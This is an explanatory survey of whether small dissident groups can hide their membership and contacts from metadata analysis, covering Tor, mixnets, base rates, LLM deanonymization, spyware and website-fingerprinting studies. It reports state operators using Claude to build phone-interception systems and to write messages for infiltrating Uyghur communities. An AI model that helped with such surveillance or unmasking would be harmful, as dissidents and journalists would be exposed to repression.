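# Can dissident coordination survive machine-learning analysis of metadata and behavior?

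## What a small group has to hide, and from whom

Dissidents, activists and journalists who work under a hostile government have to agree on plans, pass documents to each other and arrange places to meet, and most of them now do at least part of this by phone or over the internet. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp protect what they write with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. A government that intercepts the message can often still collect its metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as who sent it, to whom, when, from where and how large it was.

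Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, described "the traffic analysis problem" as keeping confidential "who converses with whom, and when they converse", and expected it to matter more as electronic mail spread. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a guide for engineers who design internet standards, define traffic analysis as inference from the presence, absence, amount, direction, timing, size or frequency of traffic, even when the traffic is encrypted. Absence is included because a phone that goes silent every Thursday evening shows as regular a pattern as one that rings at that time.

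Reading such patterns used to require people, which made it expensive. Machine learning, meaning software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can now do much of this work, and it can go through the records of a whole city as easily as those of one suspect. *Echomix* (2025), which describes a newer anonymity system, points out that surveillance actors have used metadata "even to exert lethal force".

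### Four secrets

A group of twenty people who put out an underground newspaper would have four things to hide: who its members are, which of them talk to each other, when and where they meet, and that the group exists. One of these can be exposed while the others stay secret. Hiding the group's existence helps because police who do not know of a newspaper do not look for its editors.

The standard terms for three of these come from Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010). A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out of the anonymity set, the set of people who could have performed the action. Two people have relationship anonymity when an outsider cannot tell that messages from one go to the other. Something is undetectable when the observer cannot tell whether it exists. Pfitzmann and Hansen wrote this last definition for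 messages, but it also applies to a group.

These properties differ in strength. If outsiders can't work out who sent a message, they can't work out who wrote to whom, but the reverse does not hold. The police may know that Anna sends and Boris receives something encrypted every evening, and still have no way to connect the two. But both are then on a list of people who use software for secret communication, which in some countries is enough reason for the police to visit them.

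Meetings differ from the group's other secrets because no messaging system can protect them. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume, for every technique they discuss, that people's devices do not emit identifying signals. They note that anyone who carries a mobile phone, which keeps updating its location with the network, should not be surprised to be tracked. If twenty people bring their phones to the same apartment, the phones' locations could reveal the meeting even if their messaging software is flawless.

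The size of the anonymity set depends on what the observer already knows. The set can only shrink, because observers keep records and someone who joins a network tomorrow cannot have sent yesterday's message. A large set also doesn't protect everyone in it equally. If the police already think Anna is the most likely author, a million more users do not help her. A well-known example involves Tor, a volunteer-run network that conceals which sites a person visits. After a bomb threat at Harvard, investigators searched the campus connection logs and found a single Tor user to suspect. Perry (2023), in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, notes that nobody traced any traffic through Tor in that case. The logs narrowed the anonymity set from Tor's users worldwide to the far smaller group who had used it on that campus.

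### Who is watching

An observer's position determines which of the four secrets it can learn. The nearest observer is usually the internet provider or phone operator. It generally knows the customer's name, and it sees when the customer connects, to what, and how much data goes each way. A phone operator also knows roughly where the phone is. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* that ordinary web encryption (HTTPS, shown by the padlock in a browser) hides the content of a page but gives no anonymity. A virtual private network, or VPN, routes everything through one company's server. This hides the destination from the internet provider but reveals it to the VPN company, which sees both the customer's identity and the customer's activity.

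A platform is the company behind a messaging app or a social network. Cooper and colleagues call it an intermediary because the communication cannot happen without it. Unlike an eavesdropper, it therefore has at least tacit permission to be there. Even a platform that cannot read messages may know which account writes to which, unless its engineers deliberately designed the system to prevent this. It may also hold phone numbers and address books. A government can get all this with a court order or by threatening the platform's local staff.

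Relay operators run the machines that make up an anonymity network. In Tor, no single relay reveals to its operator both who the user is and which site the user is visiting. But Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, show why the first relay in a connection is a good place to monitor users from. Its operator can see the user's real internet address, and the user's software typically keeps the same first relay for months. When the user loads several pages at once, the operator can also separate the streams of traffic, while an internet provider sees them mixed together. Volunteers run most relays, and a police force can volunteer too.

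A data buyer purchases metadata instead of tapping lines. *Echomix* calls metadata a "primary stock of data brokers", the firms that collect personal records and resell them. The buyer gets whatever apps and advertisers happened to gather. This data may be patchy and out of date, but it may also cover people in countries where the buyer has no power over any phone company.

Technology protects a group least well against an infiltrator. *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025) presents PingPong, a messaging system meant to protect its users even under the very cautious assumption that an attacker controls all but two of the accounts on it. But the paper treats a treacherous friend as a separate problem, because whoever controls the friend's account inevitably sees the victim's conversations with it and can learn more from how and when the victim responds. Relationship anonymity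 and undetectability are also defined only against outsiders, since nobody can hide a message from the person who receives it.

The observer with the widest view is the global passive adversary, who sees all traffic on a network but does not alter it. For Tor, this would mean watching every entrance and every exit. Anonymity researchers often design against this observer because a system that survives it will survive weaker ones. It is doubtful that anyone sees the whole internet this way, but a government that controls every carrier in its territory comes close for messages that never leave the country. Perry also argues that the line between local and global has blurred, since an observer with a limited view can use outside data to roughly approximate the global one. Observers can pool their data too. For example, an interior ministry may give orders to the phone operator, put pressure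 on the platform, buy from the broker and pay the informer.

### Tor, mixnets and mesh networks

Tor sends a user's traffic through three relays. The user's software wraps the data in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer, which gives it access only to the addresses of the machines immediately before and after it. The first relay, called the guard, has the user's address but not the destination. The exit relay has the destination but not the user's address, and the middle relay has neither. Data travels in cells of 512 bytes, which the relays pass on without deliberate delay, making Tor quick enough for ordinary browsing. As a result, traffic enters and leaves the network with similar timing, and someone who watches both ends can try to match them. Tor's original defense was that few observers would be able to watch both ends. If an observer watches a tenth of the entrance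 capacity and a tenth of the exit capacity, and the user's software picks relays at random, the observer sees both ends of about one connection in a hundred (a tenth of a tenth). Perry keeps that estimate as a baseline but warns that it fails once the observer can influence which relays people use. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004) wrote in *Tor*, the paper that introduced the system, that it does not protect against a global passive adversary, meaning one who can watch all traffic on the network, and does not try to conceal who is connected to it.

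A mixnet, an idea introduced by Chaum, delays messages so that an observer can't easily match those going in with those coming out. Each "mix" is a computer that collects a batch of sealed messages of the same size, strips a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in a new order. It also discards duplicates, because an observer could trace an item that appeared twice in both the input and the output. Several mixes in a row are safer than one, since a single honest mix hides the correspondence even if the observer controls the rest. *LLMix* (Mavroudis and Elahi, 2025) explains that each relay in a modern mixnet holds messages for a while so that messages from different people are there together, and that this delay distinguishes a mixnet from Tor. Without cover traffic, meaning dummy messages that hide when real ones are sent, an observer of a classical mixnet can still see who sends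 and receives messages, and when. Chaum's solution was for everybody to submit the same number of messages to every batch, including dummies, and search the entire output for their own mail. He conceded that this might be too burdensome for some participants, and *LLMix* calls the equal-numbers rule "completely impractical". Real mixnets therefore offer weaker protection, and how much they reveal to an observer who watches for a long time depends on the mixing strategy.

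In a mesh network, messages hop from phone to phone by short-range radio until they reach their recipient, without using the internet or a phone network. No operator keeps a log, and the mesh keeps working if a government shuts down the internet. That removes several observers but adds others, because every participant's phone may carry other people's messages and anybody within radio range can listen. Removing the operator therefore does not hide the metadata. *FoSAM* (2026), a design for anonymous messaging in ad-hoc networks (networks that devices form among themselves), pessimistically assumes that the adversary hears everything on the network and can send packets of its own. The design is meant to conceal who receives a message, and to keep past messages concealed even after the recipient hands over the keys, which is useful where the police seize phones. The version in the paper does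 not hide communication patterns.

### Twenty members in a million people

All of these observers end up with clues, and a clue is only as good as the list of names it produces. Suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people contains the twenty who make the newspaper. The base rate, which is how common the thing searched for is in the population searched, is then 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Suppose further that the police have an automated test that scores everyone's phone records. Its recall, the share of true targets that it finds, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake, is 0.5%. Most people would call that an excellent test. Applied to the whole city, it gives these results:

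| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | about 5,000 | about 994,980 | 999,980 |

Recall, from the top row, is 18 of 20. Precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are right, comes from the first column and is 18 out of about 5,018, or roughly 0.4%. The test wrongly flags only one innocent person in 200, but there are so many innocent people that they make up nearly all of the list. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accusations that are false. Perry gives a similar case, in which 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% yield a precision of about 8.3% when the base rate is 0.01%, and warns readers to be wary of any paper that reports precision without stating the base rate.

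If the police run a second test with the same rates on the 5,018 people they have flagged, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps about 16 of the 18 members (90%) and about 25 of the 5,000 others (0.5%). Precision rises to about 39%. Each flag multiplies the odds that a person is a member by 180, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. Those odds start at 1 to 50,000 and rise to about 1 to 278 after one flag and about 1 to 1.5 after two. A third independent test would leave about 15 members and, most likely, nobody else.

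This is the best argument for fearing machine learning on metadata, since a state can multiply many weak signals together, but it depends on those signals being independent, and real signals rarely are. Consider a member's cousin, who phones the member, visits the member's apartment and knows half of the member's friends. Tests built on calls, locations and friendships will all wrongly flag the cousin because the two are related. If the second test repeats even a tenth of the first test's mistakes, some 500 outsiders stay on the list and precision is about 3% instead of 39%. Perry asks anyone who multiplies probabilities this way to state the dependencies, and a reader can fairly ask the same of any vendor who promises to find dissidents by "fusing" data.

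Police can also raise the base rate by searching fewer people. Suppose an informer reports that all twenty members attended a public lecture along with 180 others. The first test alone, run on those 200 people, flags 18 members and about one outsider, for a precision of around 95%. Perry records a similar American case, in which an informant in a group brought one person under suspicion and the FBI then watched that person's Wi-Fi to confirm that a particular account was theirs. A method that is hopeless for searching a whole population may therefore be good enough for checking a few suspects.

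How much precision a state needs depends on what it means to do with the list. A court that takes reasonable doubt seriously cannot convict on a precision of 39%, let alone 0.4%. A government willing to punish the innocent has more use for recall than for precision. It can detain everyone the first test flags, which would catch 18 of the twenty along with some 5,000 other people, or it can narrow the list by questioning people or searching their phones. People who are falsely flagged are not safe even where courts work properly. Perry writes that when investigators have used connection records to look for Tor users who had posted violent threats, they have in most cases ended up "hassling unrelated Tor users" and never found the person who posted.

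## Three answers to the question

Whether the police find the twenty people behind the underground newspaper depends partly on how many leads they can follow, whether those leads exist at all, and what the police can learn without any analysis, for example by unlocking a phone. People who write about surveillance tend to stress one of these above the others, which gives three different answers to whether private organising can survive AI. Most of them were writing about a narrower subject, such as forum posts or a single messaging system, and readers often draw broader conclusions from their work than the writers did.

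### Investigators used to be expensive

Most people are protected because nobody has the time to look for them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, call this practical obscurity, the assumption that unmasking people is possible in theory but costs too much to do broadly. They conclude that this assumption "no longer holds" for people who post under pseudonyms.

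Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. They also note that Narayanan and Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Yet pseudonymous forum accounts mostly stayed pseudonymous. Lermen and colleagues explain that the older methods needed data in tables, with columns for details such as film ratings or birth dates, whereas a forum account consists of years of free-form remarks. Turning those remarks into clues took a skilled person, and agencies reserved such people for important targets.

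A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do that reading. It can detect that a user trained as a nurse, grew up in a port city and keeps bees, then search for people who fit and compare the most likely matches. Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but that the cost has changed. Their system took minutes and cost $1 to $4 per profile, where a person might have needed hours.

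Suppose a government wants to identify the people behind 10,000 accounts that criticise it. One investigator spending four hours on each account would need 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. Automated analysis at $1 to $4 per account would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a police department can afford even if most attempts fail.

The change matters most for people whom nobody would have spent a week investigating before, and who never expected anyone to. Most members of most dissident groups are probably in that position. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the research, *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026), suggested that "high-value targets" already had to be careful and may be no worse off.

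Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because the work breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, and each of those steps looks harmless.

The journalist Kelsey Piper came to a similar conclusion in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, after Claude named her as the author of short passages she had never published. Piper is a committed defender of anonymity and doesn't welcome what she predicts. She expects AI models to need less and less public writing to identify someone, so that within a year or two an employer could paste in a detailed anonymous review and learn which former employee wrote it.

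Piper's evidence doesn't quite fit the claim that only labour was scarce. Lermen and colleagues' system works mainly from what people say about their jobs, interests and lives. But Piper thinks Claude picked up "imperceptible tics" in her prose, and the reasons it gave for its guesses were often nonsense. Few detectives could have used a clue like that, however much they were paid. If she is right, AI adds a new kind of evidence as well as cheaper labour, which is worse for careful people who never mention their town or job.

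Neither Piper nor Lermen and colleagues claim that AI ends private coordination. They write about pseudonymous posts, drafts and chat transcripts, and they acknowledge limits to their findings. Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and the AI could not identify the writers. She calls such people "currently safe". Lermen and colleagues tested some accounts that people had openly linked to their real identities, after removing the links. In other tests they split one person's Reddit history in two and tried to match the halves. They warn that both kinds of profile may be easier to match than real pseudonymous accounts, so the share they matched could be too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people, because a cautious attacker can decline to guess when there is little evidence.

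The view that AI ends private coordination for most people also requires that the cost of analyzing phone records, contact lists and encrypted traffic has fallen just as sharply. That is less clear. Phone records already come in tables, so software could search them long before LLMs existed. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding that four points in time and space single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. People stayed obscure in such data mostly because whoever was looking for them did not have the records.

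### What the observer never receives

Mixnet designers care more about how much the recorded traffic can reveal than about how expensive it is to analyse. For example, Anna might write to Boris while Clara writes to David, or Anna might write to David while Clara writes to Boris. If everything the police could record is equally likely in both cases, no analysis of the recordings can tell them which one happened. Even with more computers or a better model, they would be right only half the time.

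Real systems hide things imperfectly. The total variation distance, d, measures how different the two evenings look to the observer. It is 0 when every possible recording is as likely on one evening as on the other, and 1 when no recording could come from both. If the observer starts out thinking the two evenings equally likely, the best possible method of analysis is right (1 + d)/2 of the time, or 55% when d is 0.1. Machine learning may help an observer approach this accuracy but not exceed it.

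Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues (2017), in *The Loopix Anonymity System*, use almost exactly this pair of evenings to define what their mixnet, Loopix, has to hide. The observer they have in mind watches the entire network and may also run some of the mixes. Like Chaum's mixnet, Loopix makes every message the same size. It also removes other patterns that such an observer could use:

- Each user's software sends messages at random moments, at a fixed average rate. If the user has written nothing, it sends a dummy, so a busy evening looks like an idle one.
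- The provider, a server that stores a user's incoming mail, hands over the same number of messages at each request and makes up any shortfall with dummies.
- Each mix holds each message for a random time.

The random times come from an exponential distribution, so an observer can't use how long a message has already waited to predict how much longer it will wait. Suppose a mix holds two messages, one that arrived five seconds ago and one that arrived just now. If the observer sees one leave, it is equally likely to be either. If the mix instead held every message for between four and six seconds, the observer would know that the older one had left.

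This adds delay and uses extra bandwidth. A message takes seconds to arrive, which is fine for email or chat, and the software keeps sending even when nobody has anything to say. Users also have to trust some of the people who run the system. At least some of the mixes must be honest, and Loopix can hide whether someone is receiving messages only if that person's provider is honest too. Providers must also stop the police from signing up crowds of fake users. The system hides whether someone is sending only while they are online, so an observer can tell that a person who has switched the software off is not sending.

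Piotrowska and colleagues define their attacker by what it can see and control. Others can extend their work to AI because this definition doesn't depend on how the attacker analyzes what it sees. The extension is sound where the guarantee is a theorem about the information in the observations. It is weaker where they estimated security by experiment, because a better attack might find something the experiment missed.

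Tor cannot rely fully on this argument because it forwards data without deliberate delay. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains Tor, made a more modest argument more than a decade ago in *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. In website fingerprinting, someone watching a user's connection to Tor uses the pattern of encrypted traffic to guess which page the user is loading. The paper argues that as the number of web pages grows, more of them look alike, and a classifier "eventually runs out of descriptive feature information". The classifier then either misses more of its target pages or wrongly flags more of the others.

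False positives accumulate as people browse. If the false-positive rate is f, a user who loads N different harmless pages has a 1 − (1 − f)^N chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The critique gives 0.2% as a typical rate in the studies of its day. At that rate, 18% of users would be wrongly flagged after 100 different pages, and 86.5% after 1,000. Watching the same user return to the same pages doesn't help the observer much, because a harmless page that resembles the target resembles it on every visit. According to the critique, repeated visits do help an observer who uses flow correlation, which matches the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it.

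The weak point in this reasoning is that a classifier may miss information that is present in the traffic. The critique itself credits the first successful fingerprinting attack on Tor to a careful choice of which traffic features to measure, and says that earlier attempts failed because researchers simply fed raw data into the software. The traffic had already contained the clues. A better model could in principle repeat that success, whereas no model can exceed the ceiling for a well-run mixnet. In a later post, *New low cost traffic analysis attacks and mitigations*, the Tor Project invited researchers to develop cover traffic against fingerprinting, so it evidently doesn't regard the matter as closed.

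Piotrowska and colleagues vouch for one design if its assumptions hold, and the Tor Project disputes one kind of attack. Neither source goes as far as the general view that strong anonymity will survive AI for anyone who accepts its drawbacks.

### Phones, informers and courts

In the months before Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, he was discussing activism with Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, over an end-to-end encrypted app. Saudi intelligence listened in by infecting Abdulaziz's phone with Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group, so it didn't need to break the encryption or analyse any metadata. Deibert recounted the case to a Canadian parliamentary committee in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026). He directs the Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto research group that discovered the hack.

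Deibert's subject was transnational repression, or governments' attempts to silence critics who live abroad. He listed several other ways governments can get information about these critics. They can buy location data from advertising brokers, exploit weaknesses in the signalling systems that connect phone networks, copy a phone's contents with forensic tools, or force a platform to disclose what it holds. Private companies openly sell much of the equipment used for this.

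Governments that target dissidents abroad seldom face consequences. Victims told the Citizen Lab's interviewers that the police typically couldn't help, either because officers couldn't establish who was responsible or because sovereign immunity shielded the foreign government. Deibert pointed to one of the exceptions. In January 2026, the High Court in London awarded Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident living there, over £3 million in damages from Saudi Arabia after finding evidence that his phones had been hacked with Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) summarises an article in which Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen blame the general lack of accountability on immunity doctrines, the territorial limits of courts and geopolitical interests.

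Domestic law can also be weak. In *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, the campaign group Privacy International found that national-security exemptions let British intelligence agencies sidestep several safeguards, including some in data protection law. It also found significant gaps in how the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British surveillance law, applies to AI.

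If access and impunity are what matter, AI mainly makes existing work cheaper. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes roughly this position in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Axios paraphrases him as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient "rather than fundamentally changing who governments target". In his quoted words, he makes the narrower claim that officials are "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus".

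Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), supports his claim about the targets. In nearly every surveillance case it describes, state-aligned operators went after communities that the same governments had pursued before. One case also shows how much access matters. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. The government could not have used the system without the phone companies, but it could replace Claude, and Axios reports that it eventually ran the system locally on other models.

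None of these people say that algorithms are unimportant, however. Deibert says AI will certainly increase the scale, speed and precision of repression across borders. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) call AI "one of its most powerful and invisible tools". Privacy International suggests that AI may "fundamentally shift" how intelligence agencies work, from investigating known threats to searching data for possible ones. It had to infer much of this from what police forces and foreign agencies do, because British intelligence agencies are exempt from freedom-of-information law.

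Klein's point about whom governments target also leaves out how many people they reach. Suppose a ministry has always wanted to watch every exile from a certain province but could watch only fifty of them. If it now watches five thousand, it is still targeting the same group, but 4,950 more people are under surveillance.

Governments can also use algorithms and informers together. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, studied the cases in Anthropic's report. According to a summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they found that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that governments used to need for repression abroad, and that its output can help governments recruit informers. In one case Anthropic describes, an operator who knew no Arabic tried to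 infiltrate Uyghurs in Syria by using Claude to write to them in the regional dialect.

### Where the views are compatible

Lermen and colleagues describe the same mechanism as Klein, in which AI lowers the cost of work that investigators already knew how to do. They disagree about how much difference this makes, which depends on what else the work costs. If naming a pseudonymous critic from public posts used to take $400 of an analyst's time and now takes $4, the cost has fallen by 99%. If the police can reach another critic only with spyware that costs $50,000 per phone, and AI saves the same $396 on reading what the spyware collects, the cost has fallen by less than 1%. AI therefore makes the most difference where the data is public or the state already holds it, and the least where getting the data is the main expense.

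The sources also agree about defence. Lermen and colleagues note that past researchers found that withholding supposedly anonymous tables of data was generally the only effective way to protect them. Mixnet designers apply the same principle to traffic, where it is much easier to apply. Padding a message takes only extra bandwidth, whereas a newspaper column without its telling details may not be worth printing. Piper mentions, with distaste, that people could have an AI rewrite all their prose. That might disguise their style, but Lermen and colleagues point out that rewritten text still carries clues in its meaning.

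A hacked phone doesn't refute the case for mixnets either, because Loopix hides the traffic between devices, while Pegasus reads what is on them. The newspaper's members could see all of this happen in the same month. Their mixnet might hide that the editor writes to the printer. The columnist's public essays, written under a pen name, might still match posts she wrote under her own name years ago. Then the police might arrest the courier and read the whole plan on his phone.

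Deibert holds more than one of these views. He describes spyware, data brokers and impunity in detail, but he also cites the research by Lermen and colleagues and warns of "retroactive risks" for activists who once criticised a regime under a pseudonym. These activists chose their precautions when unmasking them took a lot of work, and they cannot delete the copies of their posts that others have kept.

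The two forecasts that seem most opposed can both be true. If most people won't accept delays and constant dummy traffic, AI could end private coordination for them while strong anonymity survives for the few who use it. The disagreement is about how large each group is, how well the protection works in practice, and whether cheaper surveillance changes what states manage to do.

### The questions that divide them

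Seven factual questions bear on that quarrel.

1. **Do attacks on encrypted traffic work outside the laboratory?** The Tor Project's critique predicts that false alarms will swamp them once the number of pages is realistic. Anyone who believes that AI has made Tor traffic readable has to show good results on real users' browsing, where people visit pages that the classifier has never seen.

2. **How much leaks over time?** A ceiling of 55% sounds safe, but people who organise together write to the same few others for months. If an observer gets an independent guess at the same question every day, is right 55% of the time and goes with the majority, the answer will be right about 84% of the time after a hundred days. A model cannot recover information that is absent, but small amounts of information that are present can accumulate.

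3. **Can writing identify people who are trying to hide?** The public tests are most convincing for people who have written a lot under their own names or did little to conceal themselves. Dissidents who have used a pen name carefully from the start are a harder case. So are people who have published almost nothing, though Piper expects their safety to be temporary.

4. **Do contact and location records expose a group?** Singling out one record among millions is not the same as putting a name to it, and neither tells the police which of a person's contacts are fellow members and which are cousins. If the records do give groups away, a mixnet that protects only messages will not save them.

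5. **Can people escape by going offline?** Mesh networks and meetings in person avoid the internet provider but bring in other observers, such as informers and people listening nearby. How much a group gains depends on which of these the police can actually use.

6. **What do states actually do?** The best public evidence on the use of LLMs comes from what one company noticed on its own service, and a state that runs a model on its own computers would not appear there. The summary of the commentary by Pundyk and colleagues adds that Anthropic's report does not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. Without better evidence it is hard to tell whether cheaper analysis leads to more arrests or only to more files.

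7. **Does AI help defenders equally?** Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human Rights Defenders* gives the hopeful answer. It welcomes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners, because people can choose which model to use and need not leave control to large companies. Jon Penney, a senior research fellow at the Citizen Lab, has testified that AI is making human rights abuses easier and activism harder. Lermen and colleagues also see an imbalance, since attacks on pseudonyms have become cheap and defences have not. Mixnet users may depend less on the answer, because traffic that contains no usable pattern will not acquire one when the models improve.

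## Can traffic analysis identify Tor users outside the laboratory?

Tor's relays don't disguise the timing of packets, because doing so would slow connections, as Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr explain in *DeepCorr* (2018). An observer who can't read the encrypted cells can still count them and record when and in which direction each one travels.

The traffic pattern depends on the page. When a browser opens the front page of a news site, it requests the text, then photographs, fonts and scripts, and each request returns a burst of cells. One megabyte arrives as about 2,000 cells, while a plain page of text may need only a few hundred. The bursts vary between visits, but they often stay similar enough for software to recognise the page.

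### One end or both

Website fingerprinting exploits these patterns from the user's end of the connection. The observer, an internet provider or the operator of the guard (the first relay), already knows who the user is and wants to know what the user is reading. The observer trains software on recorded visits to the pages of interest and uses it to look for the same patterns in the user's traffic, so the software can identify only pages it was trained on.

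In flow correlation, an observer watches both ends of a connection and looks for two streams with the same timing pattern. The observer doesn't need examples of traffic to the destination, because the software learns how Tor distorts traffic, and that distortion is much the same for every site. Fingerprinting might reveal that Anna opened the underground newspaper's submissions page, while correlation might reveal that her connection was the one that uploaded an article at 9:14.

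Far fewer observers can see both ends of a connection. By one estimate, someone watching a tenth of each end catches one connection in a hundred, but this assumes that the observer holds a random share of the relays. Companies that carry internet traffic between countries may see much more. Nasr and colleagues cite a finding that a single malicious network operator could be placed to correlate about 40% of the paths through Tor.

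### The laboratory results of 2018

Two systems published in 2018 convinced many researchers that neural networks had improved the chances of identifying Tor users. One of them, Deep Fingerprinting, by Sirinam and colleagues, learned to recognise websites from the sequence of cell directions alone. *Local Order Matters* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 98.3% accuracy in a closed-world test. In such a test, the simulated user visits only sites that the software has studied, so the software never has to recognise that a page is unfamiliar.

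DeepCorr, a system by Nasr and colleagues, did the same for flow correlation. They browsed 50,000 popular websites over the live Tor network and trained the software on 25,000 of their own connections. After about 900 packets from each connection, DeepCorr paired the two ends correctly 96% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method on the same data. The earlier method worked well only with about five minutes and 100 megabytes of traffic per connection, and only among 50 candidates.

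For that comparison, Nasr and colleagues let the software match each stream with exactly one other, a condition they describe as less realistic than their other tests. In a harder test with 300 packets, DeepCorr found 80% of the true pairs and wrongly matched one in 1,000 false pairs. An observer who records 10,000 connections at each end has 100 million possible pairs, nearly all of them false. At those rates, DeepCorr would produce about 8,000 correct matches and 100,000 wrong ones, so only about 7% of its matches would be correct. Longer recordings improve the result, as does starting with a few suspects.

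Later systems need less traffic. In *Early-MFC*, Yuan, Niu and Yuan (2025) report 93% accuracy from only the first ten packets of each connection. They tested on research datasets. Their observer still has to watch both ends, so the advance mainly helps agencies that already have that access.

### Real users at an exit relay

Critics had objected for years that laboratory browsing is too simple. Researchers usually had a script open one home page at a time, in one version of the browser, from one place. Real people open several tabs, read inner pages and stop loading a page halfway, and sites keep changing.

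In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso were the first to test an attack on genuine Tor traffic with known destinations. They ran an exit relay, which can see the domain a user visits (such as example.com) but not the exact page. In one week of July 2020 they observed 3.9 million traces, each a record of the cells from one visit, to 671,149 websites. To protect users, they updated the attack software as the traffic passed, without storing individual visits.

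The software was right more than 95% of the time when it monitored five popular websites. Its accuracy fell below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who monitors more than a small set of sites is unlikely to succeed.

The software's accuracy varied widely between sites, which the averages don't show. For 45 of the 95 popular sites that users visited that week, it missed fewer than a quarter of the visits. In a broader sample, it missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that users visited. One very busy address, which Cherubin and colleagues suspect was Tor Browser checking for updates, raised the average for that sample considerably. A dissident site with few readers is more likely to resemble the 262 sites than that address, although a few rarely visited sites were also easy to recognise.

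Cherubin and colleagues also trained the software on scripted visits, as earlier researchers had, and it did badly against real traffic. This seriously weakened the laboratory results, because a spy at the entrance to Tor can't see where real users go and normally has to train on its own visits. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) later released a collection of genuine traces, described in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, so that others could run such tests. They judged scripted datasets inferior for drawing conclusions about attacks on real users.

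### The 2026 test at a guard relay

Shadbeh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion four years later. They collected more than 800,000 traces at a guard relay they ran. Scripted browsers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom made the target visits, which in the main test were to 103 pages on sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular. The background traffic came from real Tor users whose connections passed through the relay. The researchers did not record these users' addresses or destinations.

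They trained five attacks on the Australian visits and tested them on the Canadian ones, so that an attack couldn't score well by memorising the quirks of one connection. Deep Fingerprinting did best, with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922.

Two newer attacks that rely more heavily on timing had slightly outperformed it on the standard laboratory data, but in this test one found 3% of the target visits and the other less than 1%. Both recovered when the researchers mixed Canadian and Australian visits in the training data. The best attack in a laboratory may be useless on a different connection, so accuracy figures from a single network warrant caution.

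An internet provider might do almost as well as the guard. When Shadbeh and colleagues took away the guard's ability to separate pages loaded at the same time, precision fell only to 0.936 and recall to 0.905. Recall fell further in a separate test, from 0.950 to 0.580, when the software was not retrained for six months and the pages had changed. An attacker can retrain it, and about 70 recorded visits per page were enough for 90% recall. But the retraining has to be repeated as pages change, which a state can manage for a hundred pages but would find much harder for a million.

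### Why the two tests disagree

Cherubin and colleagues labelled their training data by domain, because nothing more specific is visible at an exit relay. A newspaper's front page, sports results and video player therefore share one label, although their traffic looks quite different. Shadbeh and colleagues made the training visits themselves, so they could label each exact page. They argue that a real attacker would do the same, and that the 2022 design weakened the attacker for no good reason.

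They name two further differences. In the final 2022 experiment, the software was trained at the exit but used at the entrance, where the same visit looks slightly different, and some sites had as few as ten training examples. The change of position probably isn't the main cause. Jansen, Wails and Johnson tried to correct for it in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (2024) but, according to Shadbeh and colleagues, still got a median F1 score of only 0.35. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 1 when both are perfect.) Nobody can rerun the 2022 experiment to settle the matter, because its data had to remain private.

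Another difference between the studies favours the sceptics. The 2022 accuracy figures for 5, 25 and 100 sites describe visits by real people. In the 2026 study, the background traffic was real, but scripts made every visit that the software was supposed to detect. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that a person and a script should receive much the same page, because Tor Browser makes its users look alike and discards cookies when it closes. They concede that scripts don't interrupt a page or open a second one beside it. Their filtering also kept only about 1% of the real users' connections in the main dataset, mostly by removing ones that carried almost no data. An attacker could apply the same filter, but it might also remove a real visit that broke off early, and the test would not count that as a miss.

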